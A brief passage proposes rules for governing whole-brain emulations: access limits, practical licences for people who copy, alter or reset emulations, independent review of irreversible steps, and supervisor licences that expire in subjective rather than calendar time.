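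I would begin with limits on access, because the other measures assume that the people running emulations will follow rules. Next, anyone who can copy, alter or reset an emulation should need a licence, earned through practical training. Independent review matters most for steps that are hard to reverse, such as the scan, an enhancement or the first large batch of copies. Reviewing every ordinary working day would take too many people and probably encourage them to stop reading.

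Emulations who work as supervisors would need a different kind of licence. A reactor operator's licence lasts six years, which would be 30 subjective years for an emulation running at five times human speed and 6,000 at 1,000 times. An emulation's licence would therefore have to expire in subjective time. Her copies should not keep the licence indefinitely. A new copy has the same skills and values as the emulation who passed the examination, but after a few subjective years in a different job, the copy should take it again.
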